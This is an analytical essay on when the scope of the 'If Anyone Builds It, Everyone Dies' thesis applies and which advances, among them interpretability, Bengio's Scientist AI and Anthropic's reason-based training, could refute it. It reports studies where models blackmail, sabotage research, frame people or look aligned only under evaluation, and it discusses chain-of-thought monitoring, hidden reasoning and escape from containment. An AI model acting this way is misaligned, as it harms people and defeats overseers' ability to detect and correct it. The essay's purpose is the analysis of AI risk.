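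Foschi (1997), in *On Scope Conditions*, discusses how to put this into practice, with examples from research on how inequalities arise among people who work on a task together. These researchers study groups whose members want to succeed at a shared task, so an experimenter has to design a study that motivates the participants to succeed. Foschi discusses techniques for checking that the design worked. If the participants were bored and indifferent, the study did not test the theory, whether or not its prediction came true.

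Gary Goertz and James Mahoney begin their chapter *Scope* with Hooke's law, according to which a spring stretches in proportion to the force on it. The law no longer holds once a heavy enough load permanently deforms the spring. Like a physicist with an overloaded spring, social scientists whose theory fits only some cases can restrict its scope or change the theory to cover the other cases too. Goertz and Mahoney find that changing the theory appeals more to researchers who work with statistics than to those who study a few cases in depth. Restricting the scope makes a theory less general, but a more general theory tends to be more complicated or to fit the data less well.

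Researchers can also restrict a theory's scope to discard inconvenient data. The blog post *Various Thoughts and Links*, which endorses an argument by Dimiter Toshkov, reserves the term "scope condition" for limits that follow from a theory. If a researcher limits the sample for some other reason, the limit is only a "selection criterion", which may be sensible but gives no reason to expect the theory to fail outside that limit.

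### Fair restriction and ad hoc narrowing

Ad hoc narrowing means shrinking a claim's scope after contrary evidence, for no reason except to save the claim. Narrowing a claim after contrary evidence is suspicious, but the timing alone does not show that the change is ad hoc. In the 1840s, Uranus was not moving as astronomers had predicted from Newton's laws. Some of them suggested that the proviso was false because an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. They suggested this after the prediction failed, and plainly to save the theory. But they could also calculate where the planet should be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to that position.

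The same move later failed for Mercury, whose orbit also departed from the predictions. Urbain Le Verrier, who had calculated Neptune's position, proposed another unknown planet, this time near the Sun. Nobody ever found it, and Einstein explained Mercury's orbit in 1915 with a new theory of gravity. Le Verrier's proposal was still fair, because he told astronomers where to look and they could discover that he was wrong.

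Hempel rejects a general policy of blaming a theory's failures on some unspecified interference. Popper called this a "conventionalist stratagem", and Hempel agrees that it would leave the theory unable to predict or explain anything. Popper's rule was that scientists should accept a change to a theory only if it does not make the theory less testable. The proposal about Neptune meets this rule because it added a prediction, while the runner's appeal to the third Sunday in March only removes one.

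Imre Lakatos, who developed and criticized Popper's ideas, thought this was not strict enough. He observed in 1970 that some theories forbid an event "only on the condition that no other factor" influences it (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws*, 2011). He imagined an astronomer whose planet strays from its predicted path. The astronomer proposes an unseen planet, and when telescopes don't find it, a cloud of dust that hides it. A satellite finds no dust, so the astronomer proposes a magnetic field that disturbed the satellite's instruments. Each excuse is testable, yet no result ever counts against the theory. Lakatos therefore judged a series of changes to a theory by whether it led to new predictions and whether some of them came true. By that standard Neptune was a success, while the imaginary astronomer's excuses fail because none of their predictions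 has come true.

### Four tests for a scope condition

These disputes suggest four tests of whether someone may use a condition to set evidence aside. A claim can fail these tests and still be true, like the claim about ravens.

1. The claimant stated the condition in advance. People do learn about real exceptions from failures, as chemists learned from ruby, and they may add them to a claim. But the amended claim then needs new evidence. Ruby cannot confirm a law that somebody rewrote to accommodate it.

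2. People can check the condition without knowing the outcome. A physicist can measure the stress on a metal bar before heating it. An economist who decides that a market was behaving abnormally only because the price failed to rise has not checked anything. A vague condition can pass this test if, like the chemists in Lange's example, people have reasons for their verdict that do not depend on the result.

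3. The condition follows from the reasons for the claim. A spring obeys Hooke's law because its atoms, when slightly displaced, pull back in proportion to the displacement. Under a heavy load some of them slip into new positions and stay there, so the reason for the law is also the reason for its limit. Nothing in that explanation would support a limit to springs made on weekdays.

4. The claimant applies the condition equally to favorable and unfavorable evidence. The physicist Robert Millikan measured the electric charge on tiny oil drops and found that it was always a multiple of one smallest amount. Felix Ehrenhaft reported smaller charges. Millikan suggested that dust, evaporation or weak batteries could have distorted Ehrenhaft's results, and he eventually won both the argument and a Nobel Prize. But according to Hempel, Millikan's own laboratory diaries contained several sets of deviant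 measurements that he never published, and for some of them he did not even guess at a cause. Dust can also push a wrong measurement toward the expected value. An experimenter who looks for dust only after an unwelcome result will make the evidence seem more consistent than it is, even when the theory is correct.

The same four tests can be applied to the conditions on claims about AI risk, starting with "anything remotely like current techniques".

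## What "anything remotely like current techniques" covers

The phrase "anything remotely like current techniques" has at least three readings. The language-model reading covers the text-predicting networks behind today's chatbots. The gradient-descent reading covers any large neural network trained by gradient descent, whether it predicts words, plays games or controls a robot. The grown-mind reading covers any method that produces a capable mind whose workings its builders do not understand, which is roughly what Yudkowsky and Soares mean by "grown, not crafted".

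The choice of reading matters once the method changes. Suppose a laboratory builds a superintelligence from neural networks that never learned to predict text, and decades later humanity is still doing fine. This would refute the thesis on the gradient-descent and grown-mind readings. On the language-model reading, the thesis would not apply, so its defenders could still believe it about language models.

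### Which reading the authors intend

Yudkowsky and Soares reject the language-model reading because they wrote the book to warn about superintelligence, not language models in particular. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that they are not sure large language models (LLMs) are the shortest path to it. On another supplement page, *But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?*, they allow that "minor adjustments to current techniques" might be enough, or that the field might need another insight as large as the one behind AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the modern AI boom in 2012. They treat such an insight as another route to the same danger.

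Yudkowsky seems to have held this view before the book. Quintin Pope's *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) criticizes an interview from that year. Pope understood Yudkowsky to doubt that the techniques of the time, which Pope took to be training on text plus small amounts of reinforcement learning, would lead to human-level AI. According to Pope, Yudkowsky's worry was that with so much money flowing into the field, someone might find something that worked much better.

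Gradient descent matters to the argument because it amplifies whatever traits score well on measures of behavior, as Yudkowsky and Soares explain in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*. The engineers' wishes affect the result only through those measures, and different aims can produce the same behavior. An AI that wants to help people and an AI that wants people to call it helpful would both fit the training data. Yudkowsky and Soares think that today's chatbots have ended up closer to wanting approval, and that this is why some of them flatter users. They compare this to a squirrel that hoards nuts by instinct. A squirrel that planned for winter would need a brain that understood winter, and natural selection produced the instinct much sooner.

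Natural selection doesn't use gradient descent, so the argument can't depend on the details of that method. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence trained by gradient descent would probably pass through a stage of shallow, squirrel-like drives, but they call this "just one possible example" of what could go wrong. Their general claim is that "any method for growing a superintelligence is likely to run into messes and complications", which supports the grown-mind reading.

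It is also a much weaker claim than the thesis, because "likely to run into messes" falls far short of "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". Yudkowsky and Soares may therefore be nearly certain only about methods fairly close to today's. The thesis also has a separate condition about understanding, which would add very little if "current techniques" already meant "techniques whose products nobody understands". The wording of the thesis therefore best fits the gradient-descent reading, broadened somewhat by "remotely", but the reasons for the thesis apply to grown minds in general.

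Some critics read the phrase roughly this way. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* reads the book as claiming that "alignment methods based on gradient descent are doomed". Joseph Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, describes its subject as AIs that companies build or grow with "contemporary machine learning methods".

Even on the grown-mind reading, the thesis does not apply to a superintelligence crafted the way programmers write ordinary software. In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares answer "Probably" to the question of whether intelligence is understandable in principle, so someone might one day build such a system.

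### Alexander's family tree of methods

Many skeptics argue that language models can never become artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities. They conclude that AGI must be far off because it would need a "new paradigm". Scott Alexander replies in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), on the blog Astral Codex Ten, that the conclusion depends on how new the paradigm has to be.

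Alexander lists the landmarks on the way to today's models:

| Date | Landmark |
|---|---|
| 1950s | Neural networks |
| 1967 | The multilayer perceptron, a network with layers between input and output |
| 2010 | Modern deep learning, which trains networks with many layers |
| 2017 | The transformer, the network design behind language models |
| 2022 | Chatbots trained with human feedback |
| 2024 | Chain of thought, in which a model writes out its intermediate steps |

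Alexander compares the list to an evolutionary tree. Today's chatbots share a recent common ancestor with one another, but only a distant one with everything else that descends from the multilayer perceptron. He expects AGI to use neural networks, since the human brain is one, and probably deep learning. He says that even prominent skeptics such as Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus usually think the field went wrong as late as the transformer.

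To estimate when the next big advance will come, Alexander uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb on which something that has lasted t years can expect to last about t more. One version of the rule, which reproduces his figures, is

P(it ends within x years) = x / (t + x)

Nine years had passed since the transformer, so the chance of an equally large advance within three years was 3/12, or 25 percent. Sixteen years had passed since modern deep learning, so the chance of an advance on that scale within five years was 5/21, or about 24 percent.

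This is weak evidence. In 1970, three years after the multilayer perceptron, the rule would have given an even chance of another landmark by 1973. The next one on Alexander's list came in 2010, and under the rule, a wait that long had a probability of about 7 percent. In *"Obvious" Insights Take Time*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe some of what researchers lacked in the meantime. One missing trick was to shrink a network's random starting weights so that the numbers don't grow uncontrollably as they pass through many layers. Nobody found this simple-sounding trick until six decades after the first proposal for neural networks, which Yudkowsky and Soares date to 1943.

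Alexander thinks the next advance will come sooner than the rule predicts, because the number of AI researchers has grown fast and AIs will increasingly do research themselves. He also expects companies to exploit a new method quickly. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but companies spent most of that time scaling up, and they now have the computers.

His essay is about timing, but the tree also helps with scope. The features that worry Yudkowsky and Soares, selection by measured performance and results that nobody can read, come from training neural networks, which people were doing long before language models. A method that branches off at the transformer will probably inherit them. If so, proving that language models are a dead end would make the thesis inapplicable only on the reading that Yudkowsky and Soares reject.

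The next method might not have the features that reassure critics. Adam Marblestone, who runs the research organization Convergent Research, told the news site Transformer in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026) that models trained on human writing pick up roughly human values. A system that learned only by trial and error would not start with those values. In one early OpenAI experiment, AI agents in a boat-racing game earned points for hitting targets along the course, and they ignored the race and drove in circles to collect points. A system similar to today's language models could therefore be more dangerous than they are.

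### Boundary cases

**Reasoning models.** OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, recalls in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that a 2023 project called RLSlow gave the company's researchers confidence that they could scale up the training of models that form their own chains of thought. Developers now train such models with large amounts of reinforcement learning. One of Alexander's readers argues that "current AIs are no longer LLMs". Yudkowsky and Soares still call them LLMs, and cite difficulty with long chains of reasoning as a limitation that language models have overcome. The gradient-descent reading avoids this dispute, because the reinforcement learning adjusts the weights of the same network.

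It also covers some projects that aim to replace language models. David Silver, who led reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind, raised over a billion dollars in 2026 to build AI that learns from experience without imitating human data. LeCun's new company is working on world models, which learn to predict how their surroundings will change. Transformer describes both approaches as bets on large layered networks with better data and learning algorithms.

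**Reasoning without readable text.** A network can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces its next word, so models write notes to themselves, which developers can read. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* (2026) reported that a new technique would make OpenAI's Astra model reveal less of its thinking. Hashim's *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (2026) explains that the technique, called recurrent depth, lets a model do more computation before it writes anything. Pachocki replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023.

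A more radical change would be for models to reason entirely in numbers. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) treats it as an open question whether leading models will do so. Putting thoughts into words loses a lot of information, which gives developers a motive to switch. But models learn to reason in language early in their training, and it would probably take a lot of further training to get them to stop.

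All three readings cover Astra, a language model. The technique matters more for the thesis's other condition, on understanding. Wang, Low, Che and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied how well models can reason without writing anything down and how well they can control what they write. Their results, though based on imperfect proxies, indicate that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. Developers may have other ways to monitor them, such as examining a network's internal activity. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) cites a study that predicted misalignment more reliably from this activity than from the network's text.

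**Continual learning.** Developers currently freeze a model's weights before release, but a continual learner's weights would keep changing while people used it. Alexander's readers disagree about whether this needs a new architecture or is merely uneconomic while companies replace their models every few months. If gradient descent makes the changes, the gradient-descent reading applies; if some other learning rule does, only the grown-mind reading clearly applies. In both cases, developers could not examine the final system before release, because its weights would continue to change afterward.

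**Systems designed by AI.** Yudkowsky and Soares consider a chain of AIs, each building a slightly smarter one, that ends in a superintelligence. The first AI might be a language model and the last might work in a completely different way. The thesis must be meant to cover this case, because a company that reached superintelligence this way would have done so by using current techniques. Otherwise, a company could fall outside the thesis by asking a language model to invent a new method.

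It is harder to decide whose understanding counts. "Builders do not understand" should refer to the human builders, because an AI might understand its successor perfectly and build it to serve aims that no human had checked. If the AI produced a design that people could read and verify, the grown-mind reading would not cover the resulting system.

**Neural networks combined with symbolic methods.** Symbolic AI uses explicit rules and concepts. Yuan Cao, whose startup Unreasonable Labs combines it with language models, compares a language model to a dense net that always has some small holes. An older hybrid is AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its programmers wrote a procedure for searching through possible moves, and neural networks estimated which moves and positions were promising.

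AlphaGo's programmers could also write down what counted as winning, since the rules of Go define it, but no rulebook defines a well-run hospital or a good future. A more general hybrid would probably get its definition of success from its learned component, in which case the gradient-descent reading should cover the whole system. If people could write the hybrid's aims in symbols and be sure that it followed them, the system would be much less like current techniques.

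**Brain emulation.** An emulation would be a detailed copy of one person's brain, running as software. Technicians might be able to scan and copy a brain without understanding it, and Yudkowsky and Soares describe humans, too, as grown rather than crafted. Taken literally, the grown-mind reading therefore covers emulations. But the argument behind the thesis is that growing a new mind gives it aims its makers did not intend, and an emulation would start with a particular person's aims. An emulation might still be dangerous, as powerful people often are, but showing this would require a different argument.

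The argument fits another kind of brain-like AI better. *Foom & Doom 1*, by Steven Byrnes, describes a small team building a superintelligence that, barring a technical breakthrough, has no concern for human life. Byrnes thinks the human cortex is a learning algorithm that starts out more or less random, and he expects researchers to discover something like it. They would then be growing new minds from scratch. One reader replied that the next paradigm could take many forms, some safer than others, and that a truly brain-like AI might be altruistic for the same reasons some humans are.

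The table shows which reading covers each case. The last row is there for comparison.

| System | Language-model reading | Gradient-descent reading | Grown-mind reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with heavy reinforcement learning | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
| Network that learns without human text | No | Yes | Yes |
| Language model that reasons without readable text | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Continual learner | Only if it is built on a language model | Only if gradient descent makes the changes | Yes |
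| System designed by an AI | Disputed | Disputed | Yes, unless people understand the design |
| Neural and symbolic hybrid | Disputed | Yes, if the learned part sets the aims | Yes, if the learned part sets the aims |
| New mind grown by a brain-like algorithm | No | Only if the algorithm uses gradient descent | Yes |
| Emulation of an adult's brain | No | No | Literally yes, but the argument fits badly |
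| Program that people wrote and understand | No | No | No |

### A trade-off between checking and lasting

The language-model reading is the easiest to check, but it may soon be out of date. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, sees about a 50 percent chance that AGI still needs one or two big ideas, according to Transformer. If one of those ideas replaced language models, a thesis about language models would stop applying before anyone had tested it.

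The grown-mind reading would apply for much longer. It also makes the thesis bolder, because more machines could refute it. But a defender of the thesis could reinterpret the word "understand" after the fact. If somebody grew a superintelligence and people were thriving thirty years later, the defender could say that the builders must have understood the machine, since it turned out to be safe. "Current techniques" would then mean "techniques that are not yet safe", and no safe superintelligence could refute the thesis.

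To avoid this, somebody has to judge the builders' understanding before the outcome is known. For example, the builders could predict in writing how the system will behave in situations unlike those it was trained on. If they predict badly and humanity survives anyway, the defender can't credit the survival to their understanding.

"Understand" can also be defined too strictly. The argument requires only that people don't understand the parts of an AI that determine what it aims at. If understanding an AI meant knowing everything it had learned, every superintelligence would count as grown, and no progress in the science could change that, because a general AI has to learn more facts than anyone could check, however it stored them.

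The gradient-descent reading is a reasonable compromise. An inspector could tell from the training code whether gradient descent set the weights, without waiting to see whether anyone dies. This reading also stays fairly close to the reasons for the thesis. *The Opacity of Descent* (2026) argues that researchers cannot foresee what kind of solution gradient descent will find and can understand it only afterward. If they learned to understand the solutions well enough, the thesis would no longer apply, because its condition on understanding would not be met even though the technique was the same.

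But the gradient-descent reading leaves out some methods that the argument plainly covers. For example, a program could make random changes to a network's weights, keep the versions that scored best, and repeat. This resembles natural selection more closely than gradient descent does, so the squirrel example would apply at least as well.

### Making "remotely like" more precise

One could replace the phrase with "any method in which an automatic process shapes the machine's workings by selecting for measured performance". This covers gradient descent and the random search just described, but excludes brain emulation and hand-written software. People could still disagree about whether it covers hybrids and AIs designed by other AIs.

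The wording also fits how Yudkowsky and Soares treat small technical changes. In the supplement's discussion of what knowledge of LLMs is good for, Yudkowsky admits he hasn't memorized how SwiGLU, a network component, differs from an earlier one, because the details seemed irrelevant to anything larger. SwiGLU's inventors could not explain why it worked and credited "divine benevolence". Swapping such components doesn't change how training selects a network or help people understand the result, so it shouldn't take a system outside the thesis.

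The phrase is usually precise enough. If the first superintelligence resembles today's models but is larger, everyone will agree that it counts. But unlike the chemists in Lange's DNA example, people who argue about AI don't agree on what makes the standard cases standard. Someone who thinks human writing keeps language models tame might put Silver's system in a new category, while Yudkowsky and Soares would group it with language models because both are grown.

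Yudkowsky and Soares could settle much of this by saying now which systems in the table they mean to include. The hybrids and the brain-like learners are the most urgent cases, because companies are already raising money to build AI they present as a departure from current techniques.

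## Which changes in technique or understanding would defeat the argument

Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis rests on several premises, and a technical advance might invalidate one without affecting the others. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) separated these premises in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. The paper tests a method from safety engineering for checking whether decision-makers understand a system well enough to approve it, using Yudkowsky and Soares's book as a hard case.

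### The argument in four parts

One version of the argument is that if anyone builds artificial superintelligence (ASI) with current techniques, "it causes civilisational catastrophe". This claim has four subclaims, all of which must be true for it to hold.

| Subclaim | Its parts |
|---|---|
| Reachable: current techniques can produce a superintelligence | Capability grows with computing power and data; no barrier stops the growth too early |
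| Unaligned: its aims would not fit with human survival | Developers can neither specify nor inspect the goals that training produces; nearly any goal gives an AI reasons to seek power; nothing protects people by default, so an indifferent AI is dangerous enough |
| Overpowers: people could not stop it | It gains a decisive advantage over humanity; it escapes containment |
| Irreversible: there is no second try | Nobody can learn from an extinction; the AI hides its misalignment until people have already lost control |

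The part of the argument about power is usually called instrumental convergence. Money, computing power and staying switched on are useful for almost any purpose, so AIs with very different goals might all pursue them.

Barrett and colleagues call this one interpretation of the book. It replaces the death of everyone with a civilizational catastrophe, which is milder, and omits the condition about "the present understanding of AI". That omission matters because some research improves understanding without changing how developers train AI.

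Unlike the other three subclaims, "reachable" bears on whether anyone will ever build superintelligence, because the words "if anyone builds it" already suppose that somebody has. If progress stopped permanently short of superintelligence, the conditional claim would never apply and so would go untested, but the case for devoting effort to the danger would be weaker.

### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. Assume that somebody has built a superintelligence with current techniques, and give each of the other three subclaims a probability of 0.9, supposing in each case that the ones before it are true. The probability of catastrophe is then

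0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73

If new research lowers "unaligned" to 0.3, the result is

0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.24

The risk falls by two-thirds, although people are no better at stopping a hostile machine than before.

A stall in progress would change neither product. It would lower only the chance that anyone builds the machine.

Multiplying these probabilities can mislead. The product covers only one route to disaster, and a perfectly obedient superintelligence could still obey an owner who wants to kill people. The factors also affect one another. If inspectors catch most misaligned AIs, the ones they miss will tend to be the best at hiding, so the probability for "irreversible" might rise to nearly 1 for those, and the second product would be 0.27. The result also depends on how many parts the argument is divided into. The three subclaims have seven parts in total, and someone who assigned 0.9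 to each out of habit would get 0.48.

The arithmetic still shows how much confidence the thesis requires. Anyone who reaches a 95 percent chance of catastrophe by multiplying the probabilities of the three subclaims has to give them a little over 98 percent each, on average. Research could make that hard to sustain by weakening a premise without refuting it.

### Reading a model's goals

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a neural network is computing by studying the activity inside it. If they succeed, the premise that developers cannot inspect an AI's goals would be false, and the premise that misalignment stays hidden until too late could be false too.

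A single unit in a network usually helps represent many unrelated concepts. To separate these concepts, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to convert the first network's activity into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and to reconstruct the activity from that list. Many entries in the list, called features, correspond to recognizable concepts. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, says in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that the company found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, and that even a small model may contain a billion concepts. Researchers can also trace how features activate one another. When someone asks a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which leads to the answer, Austin.

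Amodei wants something like an MRI scan of an AI model that would reveal tendencies to lie or seek power. In 2025 he bet strongly that researchers would develop one within five to ten years, and gave Anthropic the goal of detecting "most model problems" by 2027. He also worried that extremely powerful AI might arrive first.

The tools have already exposed things that ordinary tests miss. In one Anthropic experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never blackmailed anyone in a staged scenario, but when researchers suppressed its internal representations of the scenario as fake, it blackmailed 7 percent of the time. In August 2026, however, Barrett and colleagues judged that nobody had yet devised the techniques needed to list everything a model aims at.

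The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, wants explanations of neural networks that are good enough to predict their behavior. In *Returning to ARC*, its new executive director says this is still far off. Anyone can count how many of a batch of randomly generated math problems GPT-5.6 solves, but nobody can work out the number by analyzing the network. ARC hopes to explain why a network does well on its training examples, predict from that explanation what it will do elsewhere, and use the prediction to improve the training. If a model told the truth only when it believed it was in training, a good explanation would show this before the model lied.

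The plan assumes that everything a network does has an explanation, and that finding the explanations is not much harder than training the network. ARC's director thinks the first assumption is very likely true but gives the second less than even odds. The director puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10 percent, and adds that if the approach fails, there is a good chance of finding out within a year.

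A tool would remove the premise only if it could find goals that nobody planted in the most capable models and use those goals to predict how the models would act in new situations. Anthropic has run exercises in which one team gave a model a hidden flaw and other teams found it. This is encouraging, but the searching teams knew there was something to find.

Yudkowsky has argued for years that even a good tool for detecting an AI's bad aims would not be enough, because detecting them doesn't tell anyone how to give the AI better ones. If developers keep training until the tool stops finding any, they may get an AI with better aims, or one whose bad aims the tool can no longer detect. His and Soares's chapter on the state of the field, *An Alchemy, Not a Science*, covers interpretability. ARC's director similarly argues that developers who find misalignment by any method may have no good response.

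This reply is strong against the claim that interpretability would solve alignment, but weaker as a defense of the whole four-part argument. A reliable alarm would not refute the premise that "developers cannot specify goals", but it would warn people while they could still act, and the argument depends on their having no such warning.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Yoshua Bengio wants to build an AI that predicts what will happen but has no goals. LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit he founded in 2025, calls it Scientist AI. Such a system would have no reason to seek power, so the design would challenge the "unaligned" subclaim.

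*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) attributes the danger to two features of current training. Models first learn to imitate people, who have drives such as self-preservation. The models then learn to give answers that evaluators like, which rewards them for affecting people.

Scientist AI's network would learn from rewritten data to explain what people write, rather than to write similar text. For example, a post claiming that a vaccine is harmful would become a record that a certain person wrote this on a certain date. Whether the vaccine is harmful would be a separate unknown. The network would estimate the probability that it is, treating actual harm as one possible explanation of the post.

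During training, developers would also score it only against a fixed collection of data, never on what happened after somebody used a prediction. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence invariance. They illustrate it with a number that moves up or down by one at each step and that published forecasts can influence. To make the number settle at 5, a scheming predictor would have to push it upward from both −3 and 3. A consequence-invariant predictor must treat mirror-image positions in mirror-image ways, so if it pushes upward from −3 it has to push downward from 3, and it can't steer toward 5. As Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, it could still steer toward zero, which is its own mirror image.

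When the system has to act, ordinary code that people can audit would propose the action. The predictor would estimate how much the action raised the odds of a specified harm, and the code would block the action if that increase exceeded a set threshold.

So far this is mostly a design. Bengio and colleagues state what the data-rewriting step must achieve but offer no finished algorithm for it. Support has grown quickly, however. LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from NVIDIA in July, and Fortin (2026), in *ALL IN 2026*, reported in September that Canada and Germany would provide up to $300 million. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, which will initially monitor other companies' systems, such as Claude and Gemini, and block dangerous actions.

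Using the predictor as a guardrail bears on the "overpowers" part of the argument, because a guardrail around Claude makes it harder for Claude to do harm but leaves Claude's aims as they are. To defeat the "unaligned" part, the predictor itself would have to reach superhuman ability without acquiring aims. Researchers would test for this by looking for errors that lean toward a particular outcome, especially where a forecast could help bring that outcome about, and they would have to keep finding none.

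Yudkowsky and Soares's warning about grown minds applies here too, since training that rewards only accuracy might produce a network that pursues something else. Bengio and colleagues reply that a hidden aim would have to distort many answers in a coordinated way, and that the training would not reward this.

Another objection is that customers want AI that does things for them, so companies will be tempted to attach a good predictor to an agent. Bengio and colleagues leave the safety of such agents for later work.

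### Designs with formal guarantees

A formal guarantee is a theorem which says that a system with certain properties will cause a specified harm with at most a certain probability. It would let developers rule out bad aims without inspecting them one by one. Bengio and colleagues offer a theorem of this kind for Scientist AI:

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

The theorem divides all possible predictors into bands according to how far each is from the ideal one. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training starts, when the weights are random. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous result would be at most one in a million. If C were a billion, the limit would be 1, which every probability already satisfies.

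The proof takes a few lines, and Bengio and colleagues describe it as algebraic once C is assumed to be bounded. It is harder to tell whether C and R are small, and nobody can compute either in practice.

Their argument for a small R is that serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. They imagine the predictor screening replies from a mental-health chatbot that slowly harms its users. For that harm to occur, the predictor might have to approve 100 dangerous replies to each of 100 users. If it had a 1 percent chance of making each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the chance of making all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of −20,000.

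Bengio and colleagues say that the figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But someone worried about misalignment would deny that the mistakes are independent, because a single bad aim could produce all 10,000 together. If one predictor in a million had such an aim, the chance of the whole pattern would be at least one in a million, however many mistakes it involved. The dispute over the theorem therefore depends on how often training produces hidden aims, which is the question the theorem was meant to settle.

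The guarantee has other gaps. Even an ideal predictor might approve many actions that are acceptable individually but harmful together. If each of 1,000 approvals raised the log-odds of disaster by 0.01, and the effects added up, the odds would multiply by about 22,000, for example from one in a million to about one in 45. Designers also have to define harm. Bengio and colleagues think a definition that could withstand strong optimization would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself, but that theirs can be imperfect because it affects only the guardrail. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the argument as a formal case based on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee". *AI Safety* (2026) would put such a predictor inside a larger system with independent checks, so that safety wouldn't depend on one theorem.

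Unusually, this safety argument includes a way to challenge it. Researchers could train many predictors from different random starting points and search the bands for dangerous ones. Finding many in one band would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would be much weaker evidence for it, as Bengio and colleagues admit. The guarantee would defeat the risk argument only with evidence that C and R are small for very capable predictors, where accidental hidden aims matter most. Until then, a proponent of the risk claim can fairly say that the theorem only shifts the uncertainty to the sizes of C and R.

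### Teaching reasons as well as behavior

Anthropic's work on teaching models the reasons for correct behavior is closest to current practice. It challenges the premise that developers cannot specify the goals that training produces. A model that has learned only a list of correct actions may fail in a case the list doesn't cover, but one that has learned why those actions are correct might work out what to do.

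In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on staged dilemmas in which an AI could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. It took the harmful option 22 percent of the time. Training it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI resisted the temptation reduced the rate only to 15 percent. The researchers then generated new answers under instructions that led the AI to discuss its ethics and values, and trained it on those answers with the instructions removed. The rate fell to about 3 percent.

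Kutasov and colleagues also made training examples in which the user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. These examples resembled the test much less but produced the same improvement with about one twenty-eighth as much text. Most of the improvement came from the quality of the advice. The misbehavior rate was 19 percent when they skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written account of the character it wants Claude to have.

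Their results also show that a model can score well on a test and still misbehave elsewhere. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas that closely resembled the test, and its blackmail rate dropped to nearly zero. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such dilemmas. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues later described four more kinds of failure in leading models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

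Success would mean that good behavior spreads predictably. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) takes a step in that direction by training models on one value at a time, measuring how this changes their adherence to many others, and trying to forecast the changes before training. Developers would have to make such forecasts for powerful agents, including in situations where an agent had good reason to think that nobody was watching and it could get away with a crime.

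The obvious reply is that an AI can learn which reasons people like to hear. Kutasov and colleagues mention the risk that a model memorizes the constitution without internalizing it. ARC's director describes a worse case, in which an AI wants to be deployed as widely as possible and therefore looks aligned in every evaluation. Training would then reinforce that ambition. A 3 percent misbehavior rate is consistent with this case, but also with the simpler explanation that the training worked. The result weakens the claim that developers can't shape an AI's aims at all, but leaves open whether they can shape the aims of an AI smarter than they are.

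### Refuting the thesis or leaving its scope

If one of these advances led to a superintelligence that ran for decades without hurting anyone, whether this proved Yudkowsky and Soares wrong would depend on which advance it was. In the table, "current techniques" is taken to cover any large network trained by gradient descent.

| What produced the harmless superintelligence | Technique | Understanding | Effect on the thesis |
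|---|---|---|---|
| Today's training, with reasons added | Current | Roughly present | Refuted |
| Today's training, with a tool that reads goals | Current | Better, by a disputed amount | Refuted or inapplicable |
| Scientist AI | Gradient descent with new data and a new objective | Disputed | Refuted or inapplicable |
| A design whose makers proved that its aims were safe | Depends on the design | Far better | Inapplicable |

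The first row describes a world in which current methods were good enough, which some informed people think is fairly likely. ARC's director gives a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing methods "break down" before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and so a 70 to 80 percent chance that they don't.

A commenter objected that existing methods don't align even existing models, so it makes no sense to ask whether they will keep working. The director replied that "break down" means that developers can no longer get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over. By that standard, a model that sometimes cheats doesn't show that existing methods have broken down. The director also thinks that takeover could happen even if the methods were adequate in principle, because companies might apply them badly. For that reason, the estimate doesn't amount to a 70 to 80 percent chance that the thesis is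 false, but it is still very hard to reconcile with the book's near-certainty.

Interpretability is the most awkward case, because each side could truthfully describe the same success in a way that supports its own view. Suppose a company trains a network by gradient descent, reads its goals with a new tool, corrects them, and ends up with a safe superintelligence. A critic would say that gradient descent turned out to be safe, which refutes the thesis. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that the company had far more than "anything remotely like the present understanding", so the thesis never applied. They might also claim some credit, since they had said the field lacked understanding.

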